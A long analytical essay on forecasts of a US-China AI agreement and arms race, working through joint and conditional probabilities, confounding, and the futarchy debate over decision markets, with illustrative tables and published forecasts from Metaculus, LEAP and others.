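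The forecasters gave a 20% chance that the United States would make an artificial neural network, the type of software behind most modern AI, an essential part of its nuclear command systems by 2028, and a 15% chance that China would. Either event would count only if credible public reports confirmed it by 2038.

The second requirement, that the public find out, lowered the forecasts, especially for China. One forecaster thought it 60% likely that the United States would adopt the technology and 35% likely that the public would find out, for a combined 21%. The same person's figures for China were 70% and 15%, or about 11%. The forecasters generally thought China more likely to adopt the technology, because it treats AI as a strategic priority and has fewer old systems to replace, but its secrecy made its published number lower. A reader who saw only the published numbers might think the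 United States was moving faster.

The November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons should not lower these figures much, because the forecasters had in mind tasks such as cleaning up noisy signals and planning missile trajectories. AI can do these tasks while people still decide whether to launch.

The same forecasters expected armed naval drones to arrive sooner. Their median date for fielding one was September 2025 for the United States and May 2026 for China. They did not think technology was the obstacle, since Israel had operated an unmanned boat that could carry a remote-controlled gun since 2005. They gave China a later date because they believed its military usually trails the American one. The dates would fit a race or two separate modernisation programmes equally well, because they are forecasts of when each country would adopt the drones and don't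 cover its reasons.

The forecasters gave a 19% chance of an air or naval incident between the US and China with military casualties before 2028. More activity in the South China Sea raised the risk, while greater use of drones lowered it because shooting one down kills nobody. The forecasters also thought that high tension might make both sides more careful. They gave a 27% chance that, over the same period, China would take military action in disputed or foreign territory that caused at least five deaths. They based that estimate on how often such clashes had happened before, then adjusted it for recent events.

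In April 2026 Polymarket traders gave an 8% chance of a US-China military clash before 2027, according to Orrery's *US x China Military clash before 2027?*. Spread evenly over time, that is about 12% a year, compared with about 4% a year for the 2022 forecast. Traders may have thought the danger had grown, but the wording also matters, because the contract refers to a "military encounter", which could cover incidents in which nobody dies.

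### Which figures deserve more weight

The 9% forecast for a limit on frontier AI is the best starting point for estimating the chance of an agreement. It has the most forecasters, it is recent, and the question requires an actual limit. But the question doesn't require a way to check compliance, so the chance of a verified limit before 2029 should be lower than 9%. The figure also needs adjusting for the time since June.

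The treaty forecasts deserve less weight because they are more than a year old and fewer than 30 people made each one. They also count a treaty that only monitors AI development, which helps explain why they are higher than the 9% forecast. Extending the 9% forecast by one year at the same monthly chance would raise it to about 12% by the start of 2030, still below the 16% and 26% for a treaty. The possibility of a reporting treaty without a cap could explain the remaining gap, but a few optimistic forecasters could also explain it.

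The Plan A range comes from people who have thought about such a deal in unusual detail. They also advocate it, which gives them reasons to present it as neither hopeless nor certain. Their estimate has no stated deadline, so it doesn't conflict with a 9% chance before 2029.

People choose which questions to answer on Metaculus and Manifold, and those who pick AI questions are probably more interested in AI risk than the average diplomat. It isn't clear whether this raises or lowers their forecasts of an agreement. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous soon may think that governments will have to act, or that they will act too late. Foreign policy specialists are not much more confident in governments. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing* that almost all of the 350 respondents agreed that governments were failing to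 keep pace with AI. That is consistent with a low forecast, but it doesn't measure how likely an agreement is.

LEAP chooses its experts, which reduces self-selection, but its published results still need careful reading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction to its description of a question involving a "metaprediction", a forecast of other people's judgments rather than of the event itself.

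Among forecasts about military AI, those from the 2022 project came from the forecasters with the strongest records and included the fullest explanations. But the numbers date from before the release of ChatGPT, and most of the period they cover has passed. The reasoning is less dated, especially the decision to estimate separately whether something will happen and whether anyone will find out. A forecaster could use the same method for a secret violation of an AI agreement.

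## Joint and conditional probabilities of an agreement and a race

Separate forecasts of a 9% chance of an agreement and a high chance of a race don't show how likely the two are to coincide, or how much lower the chance of a race would be if the governments agreed on a limit. The chance that both happen is a joint probability, and the chance of a race if there is an agreement is a conditional probability.

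Let T be an agreement and R a race, as defined by the two questions proposed earlier for 2030. T is a limit that each side can check. R is a military build-up or a cut in testing by both governments, each citing the other's progress.

### The four possible outcomes

The example below sets P(T) at 9%, the probability that forecasters gave in June 2026 to a limit on frontier AI before 2029. This is high for T, because T also requires a way to check compliance. The other two inputs, a 40% chance of a race if there is an agreement and an 80% chance if there isn't, are only illustrative.

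Picture 1,000 versions of the year 2030. In 90 of them the agreement exists, and 40% of those, or 36, also have a race. In the other 910 there is no agreement, and 80% of those, or 728, have a race. As percentages:

| | Race | No race | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 3.6% | 5.4% | 9% |
| No agreement | 72.8% | 18.2% | 91% |
| Total | 76.4% | 23.6% | 100% |

Three formulas produce the figures that matter most:

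- *Joint probability:* P(T and R) = P(T) × P(R if T) = 0.09 × 0.40 = 3.6%.
- *Total probability:* P(R) = P(T) × P(R if T) + P(no T) × P(R if no T) = 3.6% + 72.8% = 76.4%.
- *Bayes' rule:* P(T if R) = P(R if T) × P(T) / P(R) = 3.6 / 76.4 = 4.7%.

P(R if T) is 40%, but P(T if R), which is easily confused with it, is 4.7%. Someone who learned in 2031 that there had been a race would lower their estimate of the chance of an agreement from 9% to 4.7%. Learning that there had been no race would change the estimate more, raising it to 5.4 / 23.6, or about 23%.

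In this example, the agreement halves the risk of a race, but the overall risk is still 76.4%, 3.6 points below the 80% it would be if an agreement were impossible. The reduction is P(T) × [P(R if no T) − P(R if T)], or 0.09 × 40 points. It equals the joint probability of an agreement and a race only because 40% is half of 80%. Even an agreement that ruled out a race would lower the overall risk by only 7.2 points. If the agreement had a 50% chance instead, the same halving would lower it by 20 points. People who want to reduce the risk of a race therefore have as much reason to care about whether a deal is achievable as about how well it would work. These comparisons assume that the agreement itself causes the difference, which a conditional forecast can't establish.

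#### What the separate forecasts leave open

The probability that both events happen can't be larger than the smaller of P(T) and P(R), and it can't be less than P(T) + P(R) − 1, or zero if that sum is negative. With P(T) at 9% and P(R) at 76.4%, it can be anything from 0% to 9%.

The two unconditional forecasts therefore allow P(R if T), the probability of a race with an agreement, to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. They limit P(R if no T), the probability of a race without one, to between about 74% and 84%, because most of the possible futures have no agreement.

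Forecasters with opposite theories can therefore publish the same numbers. One might believe, as in the example, that the chance of a race is 40% with an agreement and 80% without. Another might think that a limit would drive both countries to work in secret, and put the chance of a race at 95% with an agreement and just under 75% without. Both would report a 9% chance of an agreement and a 76.4% chance of a race.

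The limits also help catch mistakes. A forecaster might give a 50% chance of a race overall, a 9% chance of an agreement, and an 80% chance of a race if there is no agreement. These forecasts contradict each other, because the last two alone imply at least a 72.8% chance of a race (0.91 × 0.80).

### A conditional probability from published forecasts

The earlier estimate of about 62% that a signed treaty would also bind both countries by 2030 is a conditional probability. It comes from P(party if signed) = P(party and signed) / P(signed), where P(signed) is 26% and the 16% forecast for "party" is used as P(party and signed).

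Strictly, 62% is an upper limit, because a country can sometimes join an existing treaty without having signed it (accession). Any chance of that would put the probability of "party and signed" below 16%, which would lower the result.

The forecasts also change over time. Metaculus's August 2025 forecast of 17% for membership would raise the answer to 65%. Pairing the October 2024 forecast for membership (20%) with the January 2025 forecast for signature (35%) gives 57%. The answer for 2030 therefore stays around 60% with any of these pairings.

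For 2040, the 2025 forecasts of 42% for membership and 50% for signature imply an 84% chance of membership given signature. That looks reasonable, since governments would have longer to ratify. But the older forecasts, 37% and 71%, imply only 52%. At most a few dozen people made these forecasts, so they are rough, and dividing one by another adds to the error.

The same method can't produce P(R if T). It works for signature and membership because one of those events almost never happens without the other, whereas an agreement and a race can each happen alone. Forecasters have to estimate either the conditional probability or the joint probability directly.

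### How loose wording changes the answer

P(R if T) also depends on which agreements count as T. A hotline and a verified cap are both agreements, but there is no reason to expect a race to be equally likely after each.

The next example splits the same 1,000 futures by the highest rung of the ladder that the two countries reach. All the numbers are illustrative and based on the assumption that only a verified limit or a verified halt lowers the chance of a race, which stays at 80% under any weaker agreement.

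| Highest rung reached | Futures | Futures with a race | Chance of a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Dialogue or hotline | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| Declared norm | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Notification and transparency | 110 | 88 | 80% |
| Verified limit | 75 | 33 | 44% |
| Verified halt | 15 | 3 | 20% |

The bottom two rows make up the 90 futures with an agreement in the first example, and 36 of them have a race, as before. Suppose a question's author also accepts notification agreements. The question then resolves yes in 200 futures, 124 of which have a race, so P(R if T) rises from 40% to 62%. It rises to 71% if declared norms count too, and to 76% if any dialogue or hotline counts, which is just below the 80% probability of a race with no agreement.

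These versions all describe the same world. The chance of a race is 76.4% and the reduction is 3.6 points in every version, but the loosest question spreads that reduction over 900 futures instead of 90. A reader who saw only the loosest version might conclude that agreements are easy to get and do almost nothing. Because the United States and China already have a dialogue, that version would mostly measure whether the dialogue survives.

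The assumption about the weaker rungs could be wrong. Notice of large training runs might calm a government that would otherwise assume the worst, in which case the 80% for that row is too high. To help settle this, forecasting questions would have to cover each rung separately.

### Conditional pairs

Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes a format for conditional forecasts that links two yes-or-no questions, a "parent" and a "child". Forecasters estimate the chance of the child event twice, once assuming the parent event happens and once assuming it doesn't. When the parent question resolves, the platform annuls the forecasts that assumed the wrong outcome and scores the others like those on any ordinary question.

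In the launch example, the parent was whether Microsoft's search engine Bing would reach a 5% market share by March 2024, and the child was whether Alphabet, Google's owner, would fall below $1 trillion in market value. Forecasters gave the fall a 56% chance if Bing reached 5% and 44% if it didn't. Metaculus noted that two people can agree on how likely each event is but have very different ideas of how the events are related, and that a pair shows this disagreement. It also told question writers that the events in a good pair might be cause and effect or share a common driver.

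*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* takes the idea further, suggesting that readers borrow the structure of another person's forecast, fill in their own probabilities and calculate the result. Two people who disagree about arms control could do this with the table of rungs above to find out whether they disagree about which agreements are achievable or about what those agreements would do.

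#### A treaty, if the United States bans TikTok

One pair did involve a US-China AI treaty. It came from Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023), a tournament that ran from October 2023 to the end of 2024 and added about one conditional question a week. Eleven forecasters gave a treaty a 1% chance if the United States banned the Chinese-owned video app TikTok or forced its sale, and a 5% chance if it did neither.

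The condition was met but there was no treaty, so the 1% branch resolved no and the platform annulled the 5% branch. The forecasters presumably saw a ban on the video app as a sign of bad relations, which would also make a treaty less likely, rather than as a direct obstacle to arms control.

Because a treaty was unlikely either way, the outcome is very weak evidence of whether the gap between 1% and 5% was right, and nobody will ever score the forecast for the case without a ban. The overall forecast should still fall between the two figures. Someone who thought a ban 50% likely, for example, should have given a treaty a 3% chance.

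Another pair of Metaculus questions addressed the effects of a limit more directly. It asked when AI would be able to develop AI software, with and without US restrictions on compute before 2026. The 12 forecasters expected this in April 2027 without restrictions and in July 2028 with them, a delay of 15 months. The United States did not impose the restrictions, so Metaculus annulled the question that assumed them, and the pair can't show whether they would have caused that long a delay.

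#### No public pair on a treaty and a race

There appears to be no public conditional pair that links a US-China AI agreement to an AI arms race. One would be easy to write but might not draw good forecasts. With the agreement as the parent question and a 9% chance that it happens, the platform would annul the "if yes" branch about 91% of the time. Forecasters would therefore have little reason to work on that branch, even though it is the one people most want to know about.

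The author could instead ask for the chance of an agreement with and without a race, then use Bayes' rule to calculate P(R if T). But small errors in those estimates can cause larger errors in the result. In the first example, lowering P(T if R) from 4.7% to 3%, with the chance of a race and P(T if no R) unchanged, would cut P(R if T) from 40% to 30%. One resolved question could hardly show whether 4.7% or 3% was the better estimate.

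Another remedy is to run the pair of questions several years in a row, or to pay forecasters for well-argued answers instead of waiting until the answers can be scored.

### The nearest published forecasts

The closest thing to a forecast of racing under a limit comes from a two-day workshop that Metaculus held with the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports median forecasts from a group of about 20 professional forecasters and specialists, though only five or six of them answered a typical question.

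They expected limits on compute to slightly increase the number of developers at the frontier. They put the chance of more than ten in 2030 at 68% with limits and 51% without. Some participants reasoned that if the leading laboratories couldn't pull ahead by using more compute, others would catch up. Aldred notes that more competitors could mean a fiercer race, though the group that studied the question thought the slowdown in capabilities would probably outweigh this.

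That forecast is about companies under an American rule, so it is only a loose proxy for P(R if T). A count of laboratories doesn't show whether governments fear each other. The forecast does show that informed people could expect a limit to both slow AI and intensify competition, an outcome that a single question would have to classify as either a race or not.

The participants also gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring each to be open about its large training runs. They thought American compute limits by 2025 were three times as likely if a "moderate AI catastrophe" came first (30% against 10%). To count as one, a disaster or cluster of disasters only had to draw a public statement of concern from a senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council.

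*Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) uses a two-by-two table much like the one above, crossing rising or falling US-China tension with a growing or shrinking AI industry. It gives scenarios for three combinations and leaves out the fourth, falling tension with a shrinking industry, because experts thought it unlikely.

They then split each scenario into measurable trends and asked a crowd of about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students, to predict them. They measured how far the crowd's forecast departed from a projection of past data. For US-China trade in 2021, for instance, the crowd expected $505 billion, $142 billion below the projection. They divided that gap by the width of the projection's confidence interval, $156 billion, to get a departure of 0.9. The average of four such measures was 0.6 for rising tension.

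These scores indicate which way things are moving, but they aren't probabilities, and no rule converts them into the probability of a whole scenario. Page and colleagues did not combine the trends into one score per scenario, arguing that this would magnify errors. A joint probability forecast also must include even unlikely cells, because the four have to add up to 100%. In the first example, an agreement with no race has a probability of only 5.4%, though it is the outcome arms control is meant to bring about.

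### Conditional trees

The most careful attempt to collect conditional forecasts about AI is *Conditional Trees*, a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for the questions about the next few years whose answers would reveal most about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as a population below 5,000.

The researchers first interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person gave a probability of extinction and then named plausible events that would change it a good deal, usually at three successive dates. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute forecasting each one, and the researchers used these forecasts and other ratings to choose 13 for closer study. The same eight then spent about 20 minutes on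 each of the 13, and 11 experts answered a random selection of them.

#### Measuring what a question is worth

To rank the questions, the researchers used a measure called value of information. It combines how far an answer would move a forecaster with how likely that answer is. If p is the forecast of the final outcome before the answer and p′ the forecast after it, the size of the move is

D = p′ ln(p′ / p) + (1 − p′) ln((1 − p′) / (1 − p)).

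This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The value of information is the average of D over the two answers, weighted by their probabilities: P(yes) × D(yes) + P(no) × D(no). Dividing this by the value of learning the final outcome gives a percentage of the maximum, which is easier to compare between people.

In the illustrative example, learning whether there will be a verified limit would be worth about 5.6% of the maximum on this measure. A yes would cut the chance of a race from 76.4% to 40%, but the value is low because a yes is unlikely and a no would raise the chance only to 80%. With the loosest wording, which counts any hotline as an agreement, the value drops below 0.1%. Question writers who want to learn about the race should therefore avoid making the agreement easy to achieve.

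#### What the study found

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, McCaslin and colleagues found that their new ones were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold (p = 0.025). The comparison slightly favors their method, since people on those platforms choose questions that interest them, not ones meant to be informative about extinction.

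One of the 13 questions was about an arms race. The superforecasters put the chance of one at 39% and the experts at 38%, but on average it multiplied their estimates of the chance of extinction by only 1.0 and 1.1, respectively. The question scored poorly, with a value of 0.26% of the maximum for the superforecasters and 0.37% for the four experts who answered it.

This is weak evidence that a race wouldn't matter, partly because the question defined a race so broadly. It could resolve yes if government spending on AI research was worth 0.5% of GDP in both countries over two years, joint publications halved, and the two economies were of similar size. It could also resolve yes if private investment boomed and no technology company was dominant. The second case requires no rivalry between governments, so the question could count ordinary commerce as an arms race, much as a loose agreement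 question counts a hotline as well as a cap.

The full set of 75 questions also included one on an international body, with the United States and China as members, that would verify AI standards by 2050. Another asked about low cooperation between the two countries, and part of it could be satisfied if the United States made AI agreements with other governments but not with China. The set therefore covered both agreements and races, but the researchers linked each to extinction and published no forecast of one given the other.

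Their method could fill the gap. In a follow-up survey, seven superforecasters gave probabilities for all 16 combinations of answers to four of the best questions, and the researchers made sure each person's figures added up to 100%. An agreement and a race have only four combinations, so people could fill in the two-by-two table directly. Their answers would give every joint and conditional probability and would stay within the limits described earlier.

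#### How far to trust conditional judgments

Many forecasters in the study at first broke those limits by giving answers that made "this event and extinction" more likely than extinction alone, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. The survey software flagged such answers and prompted the forecasters to revise them.

Even coherent answers could be unstable. For questions due by 2030, the value implied by a superforecaster's quick answers had almost no correlation (0.03) with the value from the longer survey two months later. For later questions, the correlation was 0.99. The averages also hid large differences between people. The top-scoring 2030 question was about AI systems shutting many people out of voting, travel or their own bank accounts. Its ranking among the superforecasters was mainly due to one person, who thought the event very unlikely but would have raised their estimate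 of the chance of extinction a hundredfold if it happened.

McCaslin and colleagues say that nobody knows how accurate conditional forecasts are. That is a reason to publish each forecaster's answers about a treaty and a race, or at least the spread of those answers, along with any average.

### Faster progress and the risk of catastrophe

A race matters largely because it might speed up AI, and newer forecasts cover the effects of faster progress. In the ninth wave of the LEAP panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members for the chance, under slow and rapid progress, that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still just a capable assistant, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

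| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are the experts' medians. Optimists and pessimists agreed that the main reason for the difference is that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before anything so deadly happened.

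The law of total probability can link these figures to a race, but it requires an estimate of how much a race changes the chance of rapid progress, which the panel didn't supply. Suppose, for illustration, that progress must be either slow or rapid and that a race raises the chance of rapid progress from 30% to 50%. The risk of catastrophe by 2100 would then rise from 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4% to 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%. If companies would have moved just as fast for profit, the race wouldn't add risk by speeding up progress, but it could still add risk in other ways, such as by leading armed forces to adopt AI before it was reliable.

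A panel member who imagines rapid progress may also imagine an arms race, so the 10% could already include some of the danger from racing. Adding a separate allowance for a race would then count that danger twice.

### What foreign policy experts expect from a treaty

The Council on Foreign Relations asked specialists a simpler kind of conditional question in a survey that ran from 30 April to 16 June 2026 and drew 362 responses, 237 of them complete. Brandt and Segal report the survey in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. Respondents said which way various events would push the world by 2035 on two scales. One scale ran from two or three actors able to build frontier AI to dozens, and the other from common, enforced rules to a separate framework in each major country.

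More than 70% of respondents thought a binding international treaty would make AI governance more coherent, and 43% thought it would concentrate the ability to build frontier AI in fewer hands. Brandt and Segal found the second result surprising and suggest that respondents were thinking of Cold War agreements that limited the number of nuclear powers.

It also seems to contradict the 2023 workshop, whose participants expected compute limits to increase the number of frontier developers. Both could be right, because a compute cap on the leading developers lets others catch up, while a treaty that restricts who may have advanced chips would keep newcomers out. A forecaster would need to know which kind of treaty a question covers.

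The 43% is a share of respondents, not a probability. The survey measured the direction of the expected change more than its size, so a respondent who expected a slight push towards concentration counts the same as one who was certain of a large push. The sample came from the Council's own members and partner institutes, and 84% of those who gave a location were in North America, so it is very weak evidence of how Chinese experts would answer.

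The survey also asked about a US-China conflict, which is more than an arms race but related to one. Of the respondents, 53% expected a conflict to fragment governance, and the same share expected it to concentrate capabilities, perhaps because both governments would invest more and guard their advances more closely. Governance is therefore more useful to watch than concentration, because common rules would be evidence for a treaty and against a conflict, while either could leave frontier AI in the hands of two or three actors.

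## Why a conditional forecast does not measure an agreement's effect

In the first example of the previous section, the chance of a race was 40% with an agreement and 80% without one. A forecaster could believe both numbers and still think the agreement would have no effect, because the futures in which the two governments reach an agreement probably differ from the rest in other ways, such as how well the two countries get on.

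Someone deciding whether to push for an agreement needs to know how much bringing it about would change the chance of a race if everything before it stayed the same. Statisticians mark such an intervention with the word "do". The agreement's effect is P(R if do T) − P(R if do no T), whereas a conditional forecast gives P(R if T). The conditional forecast is the right one for an investor who hears of a signing and wants to know whether military orders will fall, but it can badly mislead a negotiator.

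### An agreement that does nothing

Suppose, for illustration, that relations are warm in 30% of futures and hostile in 70%. The governments reach an agreement in 25% of the warm futures and 2% of the hostile ones. A race follows in 50% of warm futures and 90% of hostile ones, whether or not there is an agreement. Out of 10,000 futures:

| Relations | Futures with an agreement | With a race | Futures without an agreement | With a race |
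|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 750 | 375 (50%) | 2,250 | 1,125 (50%) |
| Hostile | 140 | 126 (90%) | 6,860 | 6,174 (90%) |
| All | 890 | 501 (56%) | 9,110 | 7,299 (80%) |

The agreement does not change the chance of a race in either of the first two rows. Yet forecasters who knew all this would correctly put the chance of a race at 56% with an agreement and 80% without one. The 24-point gap arises because relations are warm in 84% of the futures with an agreement and only 25% of those without one.

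In this example, the state of relations is a confounder, a third factor that affects both the agreement and the race. We can remove its influence by weighting the warm and hostile rows by how common each is among all futures: 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 90% = 78%. The probability of a race is 78% with or without an agreement, so the agreement's effect is zero. With real governments there would be many confounders, and nobody knows the probabilities.

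Political scientists have the same difficulty with past treaties. States usually comply with the treaties they sign, but von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asks whether they do so because of the commitment or because of the conditions that led them to sign. She studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which members promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Simmons and Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can both screen and constrain its members, so evidence of screening doesn't show that the treaty has no effect. A 24-point gap in a forecast could likewise be all selection, as it is here, or partly a real effect, and its size doesn't show how much comes from selection.

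### An agreement that works but looks useless

The bias can also run in the opposite direction if governments sign because a race or an accident has frightened them. Suppose, again for illustration, that 30% of futures are alarming and 70% are calm, and that governments sign agreements in 25% of the alarming futures and 2% of the calm ones. Without an agreement, the chance of a race is 95% in alarming futures and 50% in calm ones. An agreement lowers each chance by 25 percentage points, to 70% and 25%.

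Forecasters would then correctly report a 63% chance of a race with an agreement and 61% without one. An agreement that prevents many races would seem to make them slightly more likely, because most agreements occur in futures where the risk of a race was already high.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes the same problem with an economic stimulus. Passing the stimulus might help, but it also suggests that a crisis is close, so forecasts that assume it passes are pessimistic. Anyone who expects an AI deal mainly because a disaster could force one should expect a conditional forecast to understate the deal's benefits, while anyone who expects a deal to follow from better US-China relations should expect the forecast to overstate them. A deal could come about either way, and a single question about "an agreement" would combine the two cases.

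### Reverse causation and the date of signature

The race may also affect the agreement. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight imagines a climate treaty that has no effect on emissions. If emissions rise and the climate changes in frightening ways, voters may demand the treaty, so emissions will be higher in futures that have it. Similarly, a fierce AI race could frighten two governments into signing, or a race that was already fading could mean they gave up little by signing.

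Setting the agreement question for an earlier period than the race question removes most of this problem. The pair of questions proposed earlier for 2030 only partly does this, because it requires the agreement to be in effect all year. If a race broke out in March and one government withdrew in June, the agreement question would resolve no, and the race would count as one that happened without an agreement.

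For example, suppose an agreement is in effect on 1 January 2030 in 100 possible futures, and 40 of them have a race during the year. If a government withdraws in 20 of those 40, a question that requires the agreement to last the full year counts only 80 futures with an agreement, 20 of which have a race. The chance of a race with an agreement then appears to be 25% instead of 40%. The full-year wording suits a joint forecast, but anyone interested in the agreement's effect should ask whether it is in effect on the first day.

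Specifying dates in the question does not remove confounders. Warm relations in 2029, for example, could explain both a signature that year and a calm 2030. The circumstances of a signature would also depend on its date. Governments that signed in 2027, before AI did much of its own research, would probably be unusually cautious, while a signature in late 2029 would more likely follow a scare. A question that accepts either date averages over these different situations.

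### The dispute over decision markets

People who study prediction markets have argued about this for years, because some of them want to use conditional prices to make decisions. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed "futarchy", a form of government in which voters choose the goals and betting markets choose the policies. Traders would bet on how well the country would do with and without a policy, and the government would adopt the option with the better price. Bets on the other option would be void.

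In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (June 2025), the blogger Dynomight argued that futarchy can't work as described because market prices measure correlation, while making a decision requires knowing about causation. One example was a real 2022 market, played for internet points, on whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat that year. The implied chance was 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. Fighting between NATO and Russian aircraft would explain part of that gap, and Dynomight thought this explanation was probably right. But a declaration would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and so more likely to take other risks. An AI agreement might similarly reveal that the US and Chinese presidents were more worried about AI than they had admitted.

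The problem remains even if the market makes the decision. Dynomight imagines two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Whichever coin has the higher price gets flipped, and bets on the other are void. Coin A is the better choice, but traders should pay more for B. If somebody finds out that B always lands tails, its price will fall below A's and traders who bet on B will get their money back. If B always lands heads, they'll win.

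Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, ran this as a real market and promised to reveal coin B's nature a day before trading closed. Traders bid B up to 90%, according to the platform's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

Dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts can fix the problem if a low price cancels the bets. Two traders might agree about every case in which the bets stand and disagree only about cases in which the market cancels them. They expect the same payout from any formula, so no formula can reward them for revealing the disagreement. Treaty forecasts have the same problem. Two people could agree about futures in which the governments sign, and about what happens when they don't, yet disagree completely about what a treaty would have done in the hostile futures where nobody signed one, which is the question that matters to anyone campaigning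 for a treaty in hostile times. They would still get the same score on a conditional pair.

#### Hanson's replies

Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, compare the chance of war if the United States moves troops with the chance if it doesn't, and already list "decision selection bias" among the potential problems. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the coin prices are badly biased, but argues that the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information then comes out, and somebody decides after that. To avoid this sequence, he recommends letting people with inside information trade and having the decision maker announce the moment of decision just beforehand. If the timing is uncertain, he recommends a separate market before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options.

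Both sides accept that prices mislead when the decision maker later learns something the traders didn't know, but they differ over how often that happens. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson shows a case in which prices favour keeping a chief executive whom the company should dismiss, but he says he designed it as a worst case and that the problem is rare overall. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* argues similarly, comparing the coin market to gerrymandering, an abuse that a sensible system guards against.

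*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* replies that a market can create its own confounders. Its example is a giant bronze bull in Times Square that costs half a billion dollars and does slight harm. If traders believe a country builds such things only in good times, they will treat approval as a sign of prosperity and bid up the price conditional on approval.

For an AI treaty, Hanson's critics have the stronger case, even without the bronze bull example. No government is proposing to let a market decide on arms control, so forecasts would at most inform the decision. Between the forecast and the signature, presidents would receive intelligence about the other side's laboratories and its willingness to comply, and they would be more likely to sign if it was reassuring. Hanson himself warns against letting decision-makers receive such information after the forecast is made.

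### Choosing at random

Medical researchers deal with confounding by choosing at random who gets a treatment, and decision markets can randomize decisions in a similar way. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give the example of a manager who will hire one of two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B 80%. An expert who believes the true figures are 70% and 80% can earn money only by correcting A's figure, and only if the manager hires A. So the expert does better by pushing B's figure down until the manager hires A, who is less likely to finish on time.

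Chen and colleagues show that honest forecasts reliably earn the highest score on average only if every option has some chance of being chosen, however bad it looks. Their simplest method divides an expert's score by the probability of choosing the option that was taken. If the manager had a 1% chance of hiring A, the score for A would be multiplied by 100, which exactly offsets how rarely it would count. The expert then gains nothing by steering the decision.

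The drawback is that the decision maker must sometimes take an option that looks worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that making this very unlikely doesn't solve the problem, because the rewards then vary wildly and whoever funds the market could lose a very large amount of money.

Dynomight suggests a version that leaves most decisions to the decision maker, using a 20-sided die. On 19 of the 20 faces, the bets are void and the decision maker chooses freely. On the last face, the bets stand and a coin toss decides. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* objects that this makes manipulation cheap. In its example, bets stand only 1% of the time and officials usually follow the price. A bad contractor could then profitably stake almost 160 times the value of a contract on pushing up its own price, because its bets would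 usually be void.

Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that a market has approved. One of his readers asked whether traders would also have to bet specifically on the random rejections. They probably would, since the market would still have turned down most of the rejected proposals for a reason.

None of this can be done for a treaty between nuclear powers, because no president will decide at random whether to sign an arms agreement. Dynomight says NATO shouldn't randomise no-fly zones either. The nearest substitute is a decision so close that it is almost random. Hanson has proposed election markets whose bets stand only if the vote is nearly tied. For an AI treaty, the equivalent would be one forecast that applies only if the US Senate reaches the required two-thirds by a vote or two, and another that applies only if it falls a vote or two short.

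That question would be clever but limited. It would measure only the effect of ratifying a treaty that the governments had already negotiated and signed, leaving out any deal that bypassed the Senate. A narrow defeat might also damage relations by itself, which would make the treaty look more beneficial than it was.

### Remedies that could work for a treaty

The most practical remedy is to condition on the state of relations as well as on the agreement. In the warm-and-hostile example, forecasters would then answer 50% for warm relations and 90% for hostile ones, with or without the agreement, which would show that the agreement has no effect. The questions need to use the state of relations before the signing, because the agreement may itself improve relations, and holding the later state fixed would hide that part of its benefit.

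Dynomight dislikes this method because it works only if one controls for everything that affects both events and for nothing that the agreement itself changes. Even relations between the two countries are hard to measure. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, yet Washington tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the third meeting, so a count of summits would measure relations poorly. Each added condition also leaves fewer futures in which the forecast counts. In the example, only 1.4% of futures have both hostile relations and an agreement, so a platform would annul that forecast more than 98% of the time.

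Forecasting just before the decision, as Hanson recommends, would help because everyone would know by then how warm relations were and whether there had been an accident. Forecasters still wouldn't know what the presidents had learned in private, and officials who did know could hardly join a public forecast without giving away secrets. Also, if a signing looked 95% likely, a failure to sign would mean the talks had unexpectedly collapsed, which would itself be alarming. Comparing the forecasts with and without a signing would then tend to overstate the agreement's benefit. Asking a few weeks earlier, while the outcome was still in doubt, would be a reasonable compromise.

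Forecasters could also estimate the effect directly. They would first estimate the chance of a race if both governments adopted a given agreement on 1 January 2030 for reasons that had nothing to do with their relations or a recent accident. They would then estimate the chance without the agreement. These estimates can't be scored in the ordinary way because nobody will ever observe the correct answers.

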